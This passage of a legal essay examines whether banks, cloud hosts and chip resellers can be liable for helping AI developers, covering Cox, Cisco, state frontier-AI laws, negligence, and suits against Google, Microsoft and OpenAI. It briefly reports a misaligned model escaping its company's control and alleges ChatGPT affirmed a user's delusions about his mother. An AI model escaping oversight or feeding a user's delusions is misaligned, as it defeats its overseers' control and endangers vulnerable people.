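- The provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial lawful use. Sony's Betamax video recorder failed this test in 1984, because people could also use it to watch a programme later.

Cox had done neither, and it was not liable merely for knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected the older standard, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability.

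Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the two-route rule. She would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court may infer intent when someone is certain, or nearly certain, of what their act will lead to. Someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it can be liable even if they wish nobody any harm. Under her approach, Cox was not liable because a notice identified an internet connection but not the person using it. The infringer could be anyone in a household, a neighbour with the password, or one of thousands of customers of a smaller internet provider that bought its connection from Cox.

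She also wrote that the majority's rule would allow a provider to sell a connection to a customer who says he needs a new one because a more scrupulous company cut him off for years of piracy. A cloud host rarely has Cox's excuse, since it usually knows which company has rented the cluster. Sotomayor's approach would therefore expose a host to liability much sooner than Thomas's.

Copyright has another doctrine, vicarious liability, which does not require knowledge. It applies to a firm that profits directly from the infringement and could have stopped it. Cox won on this point in the appeals court because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did. A host that bills by the hour earns more the longer an unlawful run lasts and can switch the machines off, so a similar rule for AI could make it liable.

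### The surveillance system for China

Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, faced much more damaging allegations than Cox. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government suppresses, alleged that Cisco designed a surveillance system called Golden Shield to help identify them. They also alleged that Cisco's brochures in China advertised the technology as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong, and that engineers in California kept improving the system while officials used its data to torture members. Justice Sotomayor's dissent in the Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) sets out these claims. If true, the allegations describe a supplier that tailored its help to the wrongdoing, much as *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* seem to require.

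The plaintiffs lost in June 2026 because neither statute they sued under gave them a claim against a helper. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for wrongs that violate international law. The Court had previously said that judges might, very cautiously, recognise new kinds of claim under it. Justice Barrett's majority ended that possibility by six votes to three, reasoning that only Congress should create rights to sue and that these cases interfere with foreign policy. Since the statute gives no claim for torture or forced labour, it gives none for aiding them. The ruling still allows claims for three old offences: violating safe conducts, infringing ambassadors' rights and piracy.

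The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 creates a right to sue anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. One plaintiff used it to sue two Cisco executives. The Court held that "subjects" covers people who cause torture but not those who merely assist, so helpers cannot be sued under the Act. Someone who orders torture still can be.

Justices Jackson and Kagan accepted this result for the 1991 Act but objected to the reasoning. The majority, following *Central Bank*, treated the absence of the words "aiding and abetting" as decisive. Jackson thought *Central Bank* had weighed that absence among other factors and had not created a "magic words" test. A legislator who wants to make AI developers' suppliers liable would still be wise to use those words.

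### Rules that make notice count

A warning about one customer can matter a great deal if a statute attaches a consequence to it. For example, the American copyright takedown rules of 1998 give online services a safe harbour from secondary liability on certain conditions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. A service must have a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers. A firm that stores users' material must also let copyright owners report infringing items and must remove them.

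The safe harbour is only a defence, so a firm is not liable merely because it fails to meet the conditions. Cox lost the safe harbour because its termination policy was inadequate, but it still won the case. Sotomayor argued that the ruling has made the safe harbour pointless for internet providers, because they no longer face the liability it would protect them from. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could make some of the conditions compulsory or write the required level of knowledge into the Copyright Act.

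The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 similarly exempts a host from liability for illegal content that a customer stores with it, provided that the host does not actually know about the content. To be exempt from claims for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access. A sufficiently precise notice can give the host this knowledge. The Act does not impose a general duty to monitor. A host does not lose the exemption merely because it looks for illegal material on its own initiative, which avoids the problem in the American *Prodigy* case.

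National law still decides whether a host without the exemption is liable. The exemption also suits stored content better than computation. A model's weights, the numbers that a training run produces, are information on a customer's disk. But if the wrong is the training itself, lawyers would have to argue about whether the host is being sued over stored information.

English law makes it hard to hold a helper liable. Someone who helps another person commit a civil wrong is jointly liable only if the two share a common design, the help is more than trivial, and the act is in fact a wrong. In *Sea Shepherd UK v Fish & Fish* (2015), activists had released tuna from a fish farm's cages in the Mediterranean. The British branch of their organisation had raised £1,730 for the campaign, which a majority of the UK Supreme Court thought too little to make it liable. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988),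 the House of Lords held that a company selling a twin-deck cassette recorder was not liable for home copying, though it knew that buyers would copy music. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the Supreme Court added that the helper must know the essential facts that make the act wrongful, even if the main wrongdoer's liability does not depend on knowledge.

An English court can order a firm to stop helping even if the firm is not itself liable. Copyright owners can get such an order against an internet provider that actually knows someone is using its service to infringe, and in 2011 the High Court ordered BT to block a piracy website. The provider pays no damages for earlier infringement. An order that stopped a dangerous training run in time might be more useful than compensation, but someone would need to know about the run and have a legal right to stop it.

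### What state law leaves open

The four Supreme Court cases interpret federal law, and state courts decide their own common law on civil wrongs. State courts may find *Taamneh* persuasive because it draws on the same common-law tradition, but they do not have to follow it. In *Smith & Wesson*, Jackson similarly left open whether the gun makers' practices might amount to aiding and abetting in other common-law settings, as The Volokh Conspiracy's extracts show.

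California's rule is more favourable to victims than the one in Cox. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a bankruptcy trustee sued banks whose accounts insiders had used to loot a company. The state appeals court held that ordinary banking transactions can be substantial assistance if the bank actually knows that they are helping a customer commit a specific wrong. Suspicious withdrawals and a general sense that something was illegal were not enough, and the complaint failed as written. Texas may not allow such claims at all, since its highest court said in 2017 that it had never decided whether the state recognises civil aiding and abetting.

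Section 876 of the *Restatement* also takes no position on whether a helper can be liable when the main actor's liability is strict. This could matter for AI because courts impose strict liability for some very dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and a state court might treat a start-up's training run the same way. A lender's lawyer would point out that clause (b) requires the lender to know of a breach of duty, and a careful developer has arguably not committed one.

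Congress can also bar state-law claims, as it did for gun makers. Unless it does so for AI, state law seems to be the best route for victims who can prove that a supplier knew of a specific breach. It offers little to those who can prove only that the supplier knew the work was risky.

### The start-up's bank, reseller and host

None of the three suppliers is liable for aiding and abetting on the original facts, because the start-up's project is lawful and an accident would not by itself prove that the start-up committed a wrong. Suppose instead that the start-up owes the public a duty to run a particular safety test that would have prevented the disaster, and secretly skips it.

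The bank is safe from liability if it does not know about the test. It is probably safe even if its analysts think the managers are careless, because a general suspicion is not knowledge of a breach. But if a loan officer learns that the start-up has skipped the test and then approves the next instalment, an injured person in California could argue that the officer's knowledge turned an ordinary loan payment into substantial assistance. In Texas it is unclear whether the claim exists. Under a federal statute that did not mention helpers, *Central Bank* would defeat the claim.

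A company's distance from the wrong also matters. The Second Circuit's *Wildman v. Deutsche Bank* describes a claim against a bank that served two fertiliser companies, whose product smugglers took to Afghanistan for use in bombs. The trial judge dismissed the claim. The start-up's bank is closer to the wrong than Deutsche Bank was, because it lends directly to the firm that skips the test. A bank that had lent only to the reseller would be in a similar position to Deutsche Bank, and would need to know much more before a court held it liable.

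The reseller has the strongest defence. It sold standard goods once, on its usual terms, and could do nothing about a test that the start-up skipped months later. If it merely knew that some of its customers were reckless, *Smith & Wesson* would protect it in a federal case and probably influence a state court. An illegal sale would weaken that defence. Suppose the start-up is abroad, the sale needs an export licence, and officials have warned the reseller about this buyer. The reseller splits the order among shell companies and gives a discount for buying more. These facts resemble *Direct Sales*, and a prosecutor could use them to show that the reseller joined the export offence. The victims of a later disaster would still have to connect their injuries with the illegal sale. That would be easier if the licence rule existed to keep chips away from developers without safety controls, and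 harder if it existed to protect a trade advantage.

The legal rule matters most for the host, because it can learn about a breach while it is still helping. Suppose a regulator tells it, correctly, that the start-up has skipped the test, and the host keeps the machines running. If courts extended the two-route rule in Cox to this wrong, the host would win, since it neither encouraged the breach nor built a service useful only for unlawful training. Under Sotomayor's approach it could lose, because it knows the customer and is almost certain the breach will continue. California's rule also favours the victim here.

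The host would probably be liable under almost any version of the test if its engineers had split the run across several accounts to hide it from the regulator. Such help is unusual and shows that the host intended the breach to succeed. If the host had only left the machines on, the victim would have a much easier case under a statute that required hosts to suspend a run after an official notice. The host would then have breached its own duty, and the victim would not have to prove that the host wanted the start-up to succeed.

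## Can AI developers' backers and hosts be sued today?

People have already sued Google and Microsoft over the conduct of AI developers that the two companies funded and hosted. No court has decided, after hearing all the evidence, whether either company is liable for helping. The three main suits concern a boy's death, a woman's killing and a donor's complaint about the use of his gifts, so each plaintiff claimed an injury that had already happened. It would be harder to sue over a dangerous project before it caused a disaster, because a helper is liable only if the party it helped committed a legal wrong, and building a dangerous AI system usually is not one.

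### What the state AI laws forbid

Three states have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

| Law | What large developers must do |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; respect protections for whistleblowers |
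| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The New York entry is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The source for the audit duty is *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

A developer could comply with all three laws while training a system that it believed had a 1% chance of causing a disaster. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan notes that the California and New York laws make developers disclose their precautions against the misuse of very dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack critical infrastructure. Neither law sets a level of risk at which work must stop. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden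 large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban and brought the Act into line with California's.

SB 53 does contain one rule about conduct, which requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published. A developer that skips a test it promised in its framework has broken the law, and a host that knew might have assisted the breach. But developers write these promises themselves, so they have reason to keep them vague. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An injured person could still use the breach as evidence in a negligence suit. California courts presume that someone who broke a statute was negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person.

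All three laws place duties on developers and none on lenders, hosts or chip sellers. SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A cloud company that controlled a small developer could therefore bring the developer within those duties, but the cloud company would have none itself. The revenue of a bank that lent to the developer at arm's length would not count toward the threshold.

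The start-up in the running example has $200 million and presumably little revenue, so the framework duty in California and New York would not apply to it. These laws regulate most heavily the developers that are most able to pay for the harm they cause. The economic case for pursuing a facilitator is strongest when the developer is judgment-proof, but the state laws place almost no duties on such developers, so there is almost no violation of those laws that a facilitator could have assisted.

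### Negligence

Without a useful statute, an injured person has to rely on the common law. Negligence is the broadest claim. The injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and caused the injury by falling short of it. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should be the main form of liability for general-purpose AI models, and proposes making it easier to prove. If a model behaves much as a criminal would, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, the jury could infer from the malfunction that the developer was careless. A judge might go further and make the developer prove that it was careful.

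This would help much less in a claim against the developer's bank. The malfunction happens after the bank has paid out the loan, so even if it is good evidence that the start-up was careless, it is poor evidence that the bank knew. Negligence also requires an injury, so if a start-up skips a safety test and no one is injured, no one can sue the start-up for negligence or its bank for helping.

A victim could instead argue that the facilitator was itself negligent in dealing with the start-up, and would then not need to prove that it knowingly helped. Courts have been wary of such claims against sellers. Ramakrishnan quotes a passage of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on shops that sell cars and guns. Some buyers will foreseeably misuse these products, but the drafters thought it would be troublesome to let juries decide whether each shop had screened its customers well enough. Courts have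 held, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether a buyer has a driving licence, and a chip reseller would cite those rulings in its defence.

The exception is negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to a person whom the supplier has reason to know is likely to use it dangerously. In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), Vermont's highest court applied it to a woman who had paid for a young relative's car although she knew he had no licence and abused alcohol and drugs. The court also allowed a claim against the dealer, whose salesman had allegedly been told about the missing licence. "Reason to know" is a much lower standard than knowledge, and the ruling covered both money and goods, so it is about the best precedent a victim could cite against the start-up's bank and reseller. Other states have been less willing to apply the doctrine to money. The danger is also much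 harder to foresee when qualified engineers train a model than when an unlicensed person who abuses alcohol drives a car.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. American courts impose it for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, such an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be in common usage. Legal scholars Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson have each argued for applying strict liability to advanced AI.

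Ramakrishnan sees serious difficulties with this in court. Judges have generally refused to impose this kind of liability on people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. In gun cases, they have reasoned that the danger comes from misuse and not from the sale. The rule about common usage also excludes more systems as dangerous capabilities spread to more developers. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that Chinese open-source models would match his company's newest hacking capabilities within a year and a half.

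Both difficulties depend on what a court takes the activity to be. Many companies may soon offer models that can find software flaws, but only a few can carry out the largest training runs, so training at that scale might not count as common. The rule about sellers also protects a developer less if its system does harm before anybody buys it. Ramakrishnan reports that a misaligned model has already escaped from the company that was using it internally and caused mischief outside, the first known case of its kind. A company in that position looks more like someone whose blasting has broken a neighbour's windows than like a shop that sells guns.

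Ramakrishnan objects more broadly that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, although the developer captures only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. Weil and Shavell would keep strict liability and have the state subsidise useful activities. Ramakrishnan answers that even a heavily subsidised developer would have reason to block any answer that might lead to a claim. His argument is convincing for ordinary uses of a finished model, but less so for a training run that could kill thousands of people before the model is released, because hardly any useful answers depend on the company's freedom to take that risk.

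Even if a court accepted the theory, strict liability would fall on whoever carried on the activity, which is the start-up. A plaintiff could argue that the host carried it on too, because the run took place in its building and on its machines. But a bank that lends to a blasting company does not itself do the blasting. Anyone suing the bank would have to rely on aiding and abetting, which may not be available when the main actor's liability is strict.

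### Weapons and forbidden systems

Federal weapons laws make some development a crime before anyone is hurt. It is a crime to knowingly develop a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, though the statute excludes protective work, genuine research and other peaceful purposes. The chemical weapons statute also punishes anyone who knowingly assists a violation "in any way", so a bank that knowingly financed an illegal nerve-agent laboratory could be prosecuted under that statute, whether or not the laboratory used AI.

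These statutes fit an AI developer badly, because a model that can help design a pathogen is not itself a pathogen. The developer of a general-purpose model would also say, usually truthfully, that it built the model for peaceful purposes. If a terrorist used the model to make a toxin, the terrorist would be the main wrongdoer, the developer would be at most a helper, and the host would have helped the developer. Each step adds another person whose knowledge the prosecutor would have to prove. The Supreme Court also read the chemical weapons law narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014), refusing to apply it to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the door, car and letterbox of her husband's lover.

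Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nude images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Because the app itself is unlawful, a company that hosts one can know of a wrong that already exists.

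Even so, the ban does not reach every facilitator. The AI Act's prohibitions apply to putting a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, and the Act generally excludes research and development before that stage. A host could therefore rent a company the machines to train a nudification model without assisting a breach, as long as nobody had yet offered or used the model. Fines for prohibited practices, of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, fall on companies that have a role under the Act, such as providers, professional users, importers and distributors. A marketplace that offered a nudification app might be a distributor, but a lender would not be.

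National law could also make helpers liable. In Germany, for example, breaching a statute that protects other people can be a civil wrong, and anyone who intentionally helps commit a civil wrong, including a lender, is jointly liable for it. If the EU had banned training certain systems, hosts and lenders would have been exposed to this liability earlier, while they could still prevent the harm.

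### Google and Character Technologies

In American courts, by contrast, claims against facilitators have so far relied on older rules about defective products and breaches of trust. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the app was defective because it was designed to seem human.

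In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (May 2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took Garcia's allegations as true, as courts do when a defendant asks for dismissal before any evidence has come in. By her account, two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a conversational model called LaMDA at the company and wanted to release it in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The engineers left and founded Character Technologies. In May 2023 Google agreed to supply the start-up with cloud computing, including specialised chips, and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the start-up's model, and it rehired both founders.

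Google had employed the founders, lent their company money with an option to become a shareholder, and supplied it with hosting and chips. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing and providing services did not amount to aiding and abetting. The court let both of Garcia's theories against Google go ahead.

One theory treated Google as a component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and this made the product defective. The court said it would not be enough that the app used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. On whether Google took a substantial part in building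 the component into the product, the court pointed to Garcia's allegation that the product would not have existed without Google's cloud service.

The reasoning about the cloud service is hard to reconcile with a case the court cited, in which a company that had helped a carmaker design its seats was found not to have taken a substantial part. Renting processors to a software company seems to involve the supplier less closely than helping to design a seat. Garcia's claim was stronger than that comparison suggests because she alleged that the model itself began at Google. A host that supplied only machines would have a much better defence. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's highest court refused to hold the maker of a non-defective component liable for dangers in other companies' parts, partly because it doubted that such a maker could insure against them.

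The other theory was aiding and abetting, for which the court required actual knowledge. The court acknowledged earlier rulings that a bank does not know about a fraud merely because it ignored warning signs. But it compared Google to Wells Fargo in a Ponzi scheme case, where one of the bank's fraud investigators had looked at the swindler's accounts and quickly found unusual activity. Google's employees had studied the dangers of its language models and written internal reports about LaMDA. The court thought this could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

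The comparison is rather generous to Garcia. The bank's investigator had examined the fraudster's own accounts, while Google's researchers had studied an earlier model, at a different company, before the app existed. Eric Goldman, an internet law professor, objected in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on his blog that the court could not yet consider what Google or the start-up had done since 2021 to correct the problem. If they reasonably believed that they had fixed it, the inference of knowledge would fail. He expected that the evidence might change the result later in the case.

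The inference could also discourage companies from researching risks. Google's own safety research was the main evidence against it, and a company that had never studied the model would have been harder to sue. Ramakrishnan warns that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose poorly understood risks.

The court found substantial assistance despite *Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court had excused social networks that treated terrorists like any other user. The court held that Google was different because its services were available only to highly sophisticated customers and were "catered to fit Character Technologies' specific needs." Garcia had also stressed how much Google had helped, for how long, and how close the two companies were.

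If other courts accepted that distinction, almost every large host of AI developers would be giving substantial assistance, since a cluster of thousands of chips usually comes with a negotiated contract. Liability would then depend almost entirely on what the host knew. But a host can tailor a service to a customer's size without tailoring it to the customer's wrongdoing. Google may have adjusted its service to the number of users Character Technologies had, as any growing company would want, and nothing suggests that it designed the service to make the chatbot more harmful. The Supreme Court's rulings on gun makers and on Cox, both later than *Garcia*, make tailoring to the wrongdoing seem more important. However, those rulings concerned federal statutes, and the claim against Google arose under state law.

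Google also argued that nobody can aid a product-liability wrong, because a helper must have knowledge, while a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defect it didn't know about. The court said this was mistaken because a plaintiff can still prove that the helper knew the product was defective. This reasoning would help a victim sue the backers of a strictly liable AI developer, but it comes from one trial judge, in a footnote, and the *Restatement* leaves the question open.

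Goldman worried most about the component theory. He does not claim to be an expert on product liability, but he thought the ruling might make any company that lets others build on its language model liable for whatever they build. Such companies might then stop offering their models to outside developers, which would concentrate the industry further. He called the decision "extremely dangerous" for the whole AI industry. In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so his predictions went untested and no court ruled on what Google had actually known.

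### Microsoft and the release of GPT-4o

Microsoft's position is different in the case of Suzanne Adams, because her estate accuses it of approving the harmful product. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed Adams, his 83-year-old mother, and then himself at their home in Connecticut in August 2025. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports the estate's allegation that ChatGPT agreed with his belief that his mother was spying on him and told him to trust no one else. The suit, filed in a California state court in December 2025, was the first wrongful-death case over a chatbot to name Microsoft as a defendant.

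The estate alleges that OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, in May 2024 after squeezing months of safety testing into one week, over its safety team's objections, to beat Google by a day. It also alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. The estate also sued twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. When the suit became public, OpenAI did not address the substance of the allegations, but said it was continuing to improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

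According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the case rests on strict liability, negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death and the claims that Adams's estate inherited from her. The article does not list aiding and abetting. If Microsoft could veto the release and chose to approve it, the estate can argue that Microsoft was itself careless, without having to show that it shared in OpenAI's wrong. A lender with a contractual right to approve each model before release would take on the same risk. This is a problem for anyone who wants lenders to supervise developers closely, because a lender's contractual control would also expose it to claims from victims.

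In April 2026 the Adams case was pending in coordinated California proceedings with other suits over chatbots. Soelberg's own estate had sued OpenAI separately in federal court, and that month Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that case while the state courts finished theirs. He reasoned that a claim for failure to warn depends on the particular risks a defendant knew about, which may differ for suicide and for violence against others. The same reasoning would create a problem for the Adams estate's case against Microsoft, because knowing that OpenAI had rushed its tests is not the same as knowing that the model would feed a disturbed man's delusions about his mother.

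### Microsoft and Musk's donations

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI went furthest of the three. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it tens of millions of dollars, and left its board in 2018. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI's leaders betrayed it by turning OpenAI into a largely commercial company. He also alleged that Microsoft, an investor since 2019, had aided that betrayal.

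In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's request to end Elon Musk's case before trial and granted Microsoft's only in part (FindLaw, 2026). She dismissed the claim that Microsoft had interfered with a contract and the separate claim that it had unjustly enriched itself, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). Musk could still seek Microsoft's gains as a remedy if he proved aiding and abetting. The judge let that claim go to the jury, finding "considerable evidence" that Microsoft had "actual knowledge beyond vague suspicion of wrongdoing", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

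At this stage, Musk had to produce evidence from which a jury could find knowledge, whereas Garcia only had to allege facts that made knowledge plausible. Microsoft's lawyer told The American Lawyer (2026) that the company's whole case was that it had been a responsible partner, did not know of any supposed conditions on Musk's donations, and became involved only after he had abandoned OpenAI.

The jury never had to choose between these accounts. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, it took about two hours to decide that Musk had missed a three-year limit for suing, according to Sharon Goldman's Fortune article *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claim against Microsoft too. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*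 (2026) notes that the verdict form covered only the time limit. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge had already said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. If the appeal did succeed, the question of what Microsoft knew could be reopened.

Musk's case against OpenAI was about promises to a donor, and the judge ruled during the trial that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside its scope. But the case suggests an unusual way to create an underlying wrong. If a donor gives money to a nonprofit developer on the express condition that it do certain safety work, and the developer takes the money and drops the work, that may be a breach of trust even if no safety law requires the work. A later investor that knew about the condition and paid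 the developer to ignore it could be liable for helping. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's gifts came without conditions, so a donor using this method would need to put the condition in writing and send a copy to the investor.

### Firms that both fund and host

The claims against Google and Microsoft got as far as they did largely because each company had more than one connection to the developer. A host that sees only a customer's usage and bills has little evidence that the customer's product is defective, and an ordinary shareholder gives little direct help with the product. When a company is both host and investor, a plaintiff can use what the company learned as an investor to prove knowledge and the machines it supplied to prove assistance. A company that has invested billions in a developer also cannot easily claim to be a mere supplier.

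But the useful evidence was also specific to each case. Google had employed Character Technologies' founders and studied a forerunner of their model, and Microsoft allegedly had a say over an OpenAI release. Neither case is much help in judging whether a bank that has only read a business plan, or a reseller that has delivered servers, would be liable. In both cases the developer also had money. Google had paid Character Technologies $2.7 billion, and OpenAI was one of the most valuable private companies in the world. No court has yet had to decide how far to extend liability for assistance because the developer could not pay.

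The hardest case is a dangerous project that has not yet hurt anyone. Federal courts hear claims about future harm only if the harm is imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court required an injury to be "certainly impending", although it accepted that a substantial risk has sometimes been enough. A plaintiff who feared the start-up's 1% chance of disaster, and faced no more danger than everyone else in the country, would probably have the case dismissed before the court considered what the bank knew.

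State officials have more room to sue. California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general seek an order against anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful business practice, and a large developer's plan to ignore its own SB 53 framework might count as one. Extending the order to facilitators would be difficult. In *Emery v. Visa International Service Association* (2002), a California appeals court held that Visa was not liable under this law for merchants who used its logo to advertise foreign lotteries, because Visa had neither taken part in the advertising nor controlled it. The start-up's bank could rely on that ruling. It would help the host less, because the host runs the machines and could stop the training at any moment. But the attorney general would still have to identify a law that the training broke.

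## Have terrorism-support cases deterred companies and banks?

Most claims against an AI developer's suppliers fail because it is hard to identify an unlawful act that the supplier helped with. American terrorism law avoids this difficulty by making it a crime in itself to supply certain groups. Prosecutors and victims have used this law, sanctions rules and their foreign counterparts against a banana company, a cement maker and two international banks. These cases give some idea of whether the threat of liability changes what suppliers do.

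### Two crimes of material support

Material support is the American crime of supplying money, goods or services for terrorism or to a designated terrorist group. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Material Support* lists the elements of its two forms. Section 2339A of the federal criminal code covers a person who supplies something knowing or intending that somebody will use it to prepare or carry out a terrorist crime, or to escape afterwards. A lender that financed a van for a bombing would be guilty under this section if it knew about the plan, but not if it knew only that a violent group wanted a van.

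Section 2339B, which Congress passed in 1996, also covers that loan if the secretary of state has designated the group a foreign terrorist organisation and published the designation. Under the U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, anyone who then knowingly supplies the group commits a crime if they know either that it is designated or that it engages in terrorism. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. Prosecutors do not have to show that the supplies were used in an attack, or that an attack took place. A defendant also cannot argue at trial that the secretary was wrong to list the group, because only the group can challenge its designation.

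The statutory definition of support includes money, financial services, training, communications equipment, facilities and transport, but not medicine or religious materials. Under section 2339B, a bank that discovers it is holding a designated group's money must keep control of it and tell the Treasury, or face a civil penalty.

If a law like section 2339B applied to the hypothetical start-up, the bank would commit a crime by releasing a loan instalment after learning that the start-up was on the list, whether the money paid for a dangerous training run or office furniture.

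### Teaching peaceful methods to listed groups

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the breadth of section 2339B in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human-rights organisation, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in Turkey how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations. Other plaintiffs wanted to help the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka. The United States had designated both groups as foreign terrorist organisations in 1997. All the plaintiffs said they wanted to support only lawful activities.

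The Supreme Court ruled against the challengers by six votes to three. It held that the statute does not require intent to further a listed group's illegal activities, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds law criminalizing material support for terror organizations* (2010). Chief Justice Roberts also rejected the free-speech argument, reasoning that help with peaceful activities frees a group's other resources for violence, makes the group look more legitimate, and strains relations with allies who are fighting it. People could still speak independently in favour of a listed group.

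Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, dissented in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. He would have allowed a conviction for speech or association only if the defendant knew or intended that the activity would assist the group's terrorism. He doubted that teaching someone to petition the United Nations frees up resources the way a gift of money does. The dissent would be little use to a bank or a chip seller, because its strongest point is that speech differs from cash and equipment.

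### Chiquita's payments in Colombia

Chiquita Brands International, a US banana company, made more than 100 payments to the AUC, a right-wing paramilitary group in Colombia, between 1997 and February 2004. The payments totalled over $1.7 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Chiquita Brands International Pleads Guilty* (2007). They began after the group's leader, Carlos Castaño, met a manager of Chiquita's Colombian subsidiary and implied that the subsidiary's staff and property would be harmed if it did not pay. For years the subsidiary wrote cheques to *convivirs*, licensed security firms that the AUC used as fronts, and recorded the payments as security costs.

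The United States designated the AUC a terrorist organization on 10 September 2001. According to the Department of Justice's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2007), a Chiquita employee opened a page about the designation in September 2002, on a security website to which the company subscribed. In February 2003 Chiquita's outside lawyers told it to stop paying, and they repeated the advice several times. In April one director proposed leaving Colombia, but the board decided to report the payments to the Department of Justice instead. Chiquita kept paying in the meantime, and the lawyers' notes record a senior officer's view as "just let them sue us".

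Department officials told Chiquita that the payments were illegal, though they admitted that whether to continue them was complicated. The company made another 20 payments. In December 2003 a director emailed his colleagues that "we appear [to] be committing a felony". A new chief executive, Fernando Aguirre, arrived in January 2004 and decided within a month to stop paying.

Chiquita pleaded guilty in 2007 to a sanctions offence, not to material support, and was fined $25 million, payable over four years. The company had earned at most $49.4 million in Colombia between the designation and January 2004, and the law allowed a fine of up to twice that profit, $98.8 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2007). Prosecutors decided not to charge ten executives, CounterVortex reported in *Chiquita fined $25 million in Colombia terror case*. In July 2025, a Colombian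 court sentenced seven former managers to more than eleven years in prison.

Chiquita said it was extorted and made the payments to protect its workers. The National Security Archive (2011), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, obtained company memos suggesting that Chiquita had also benefited from the payments.

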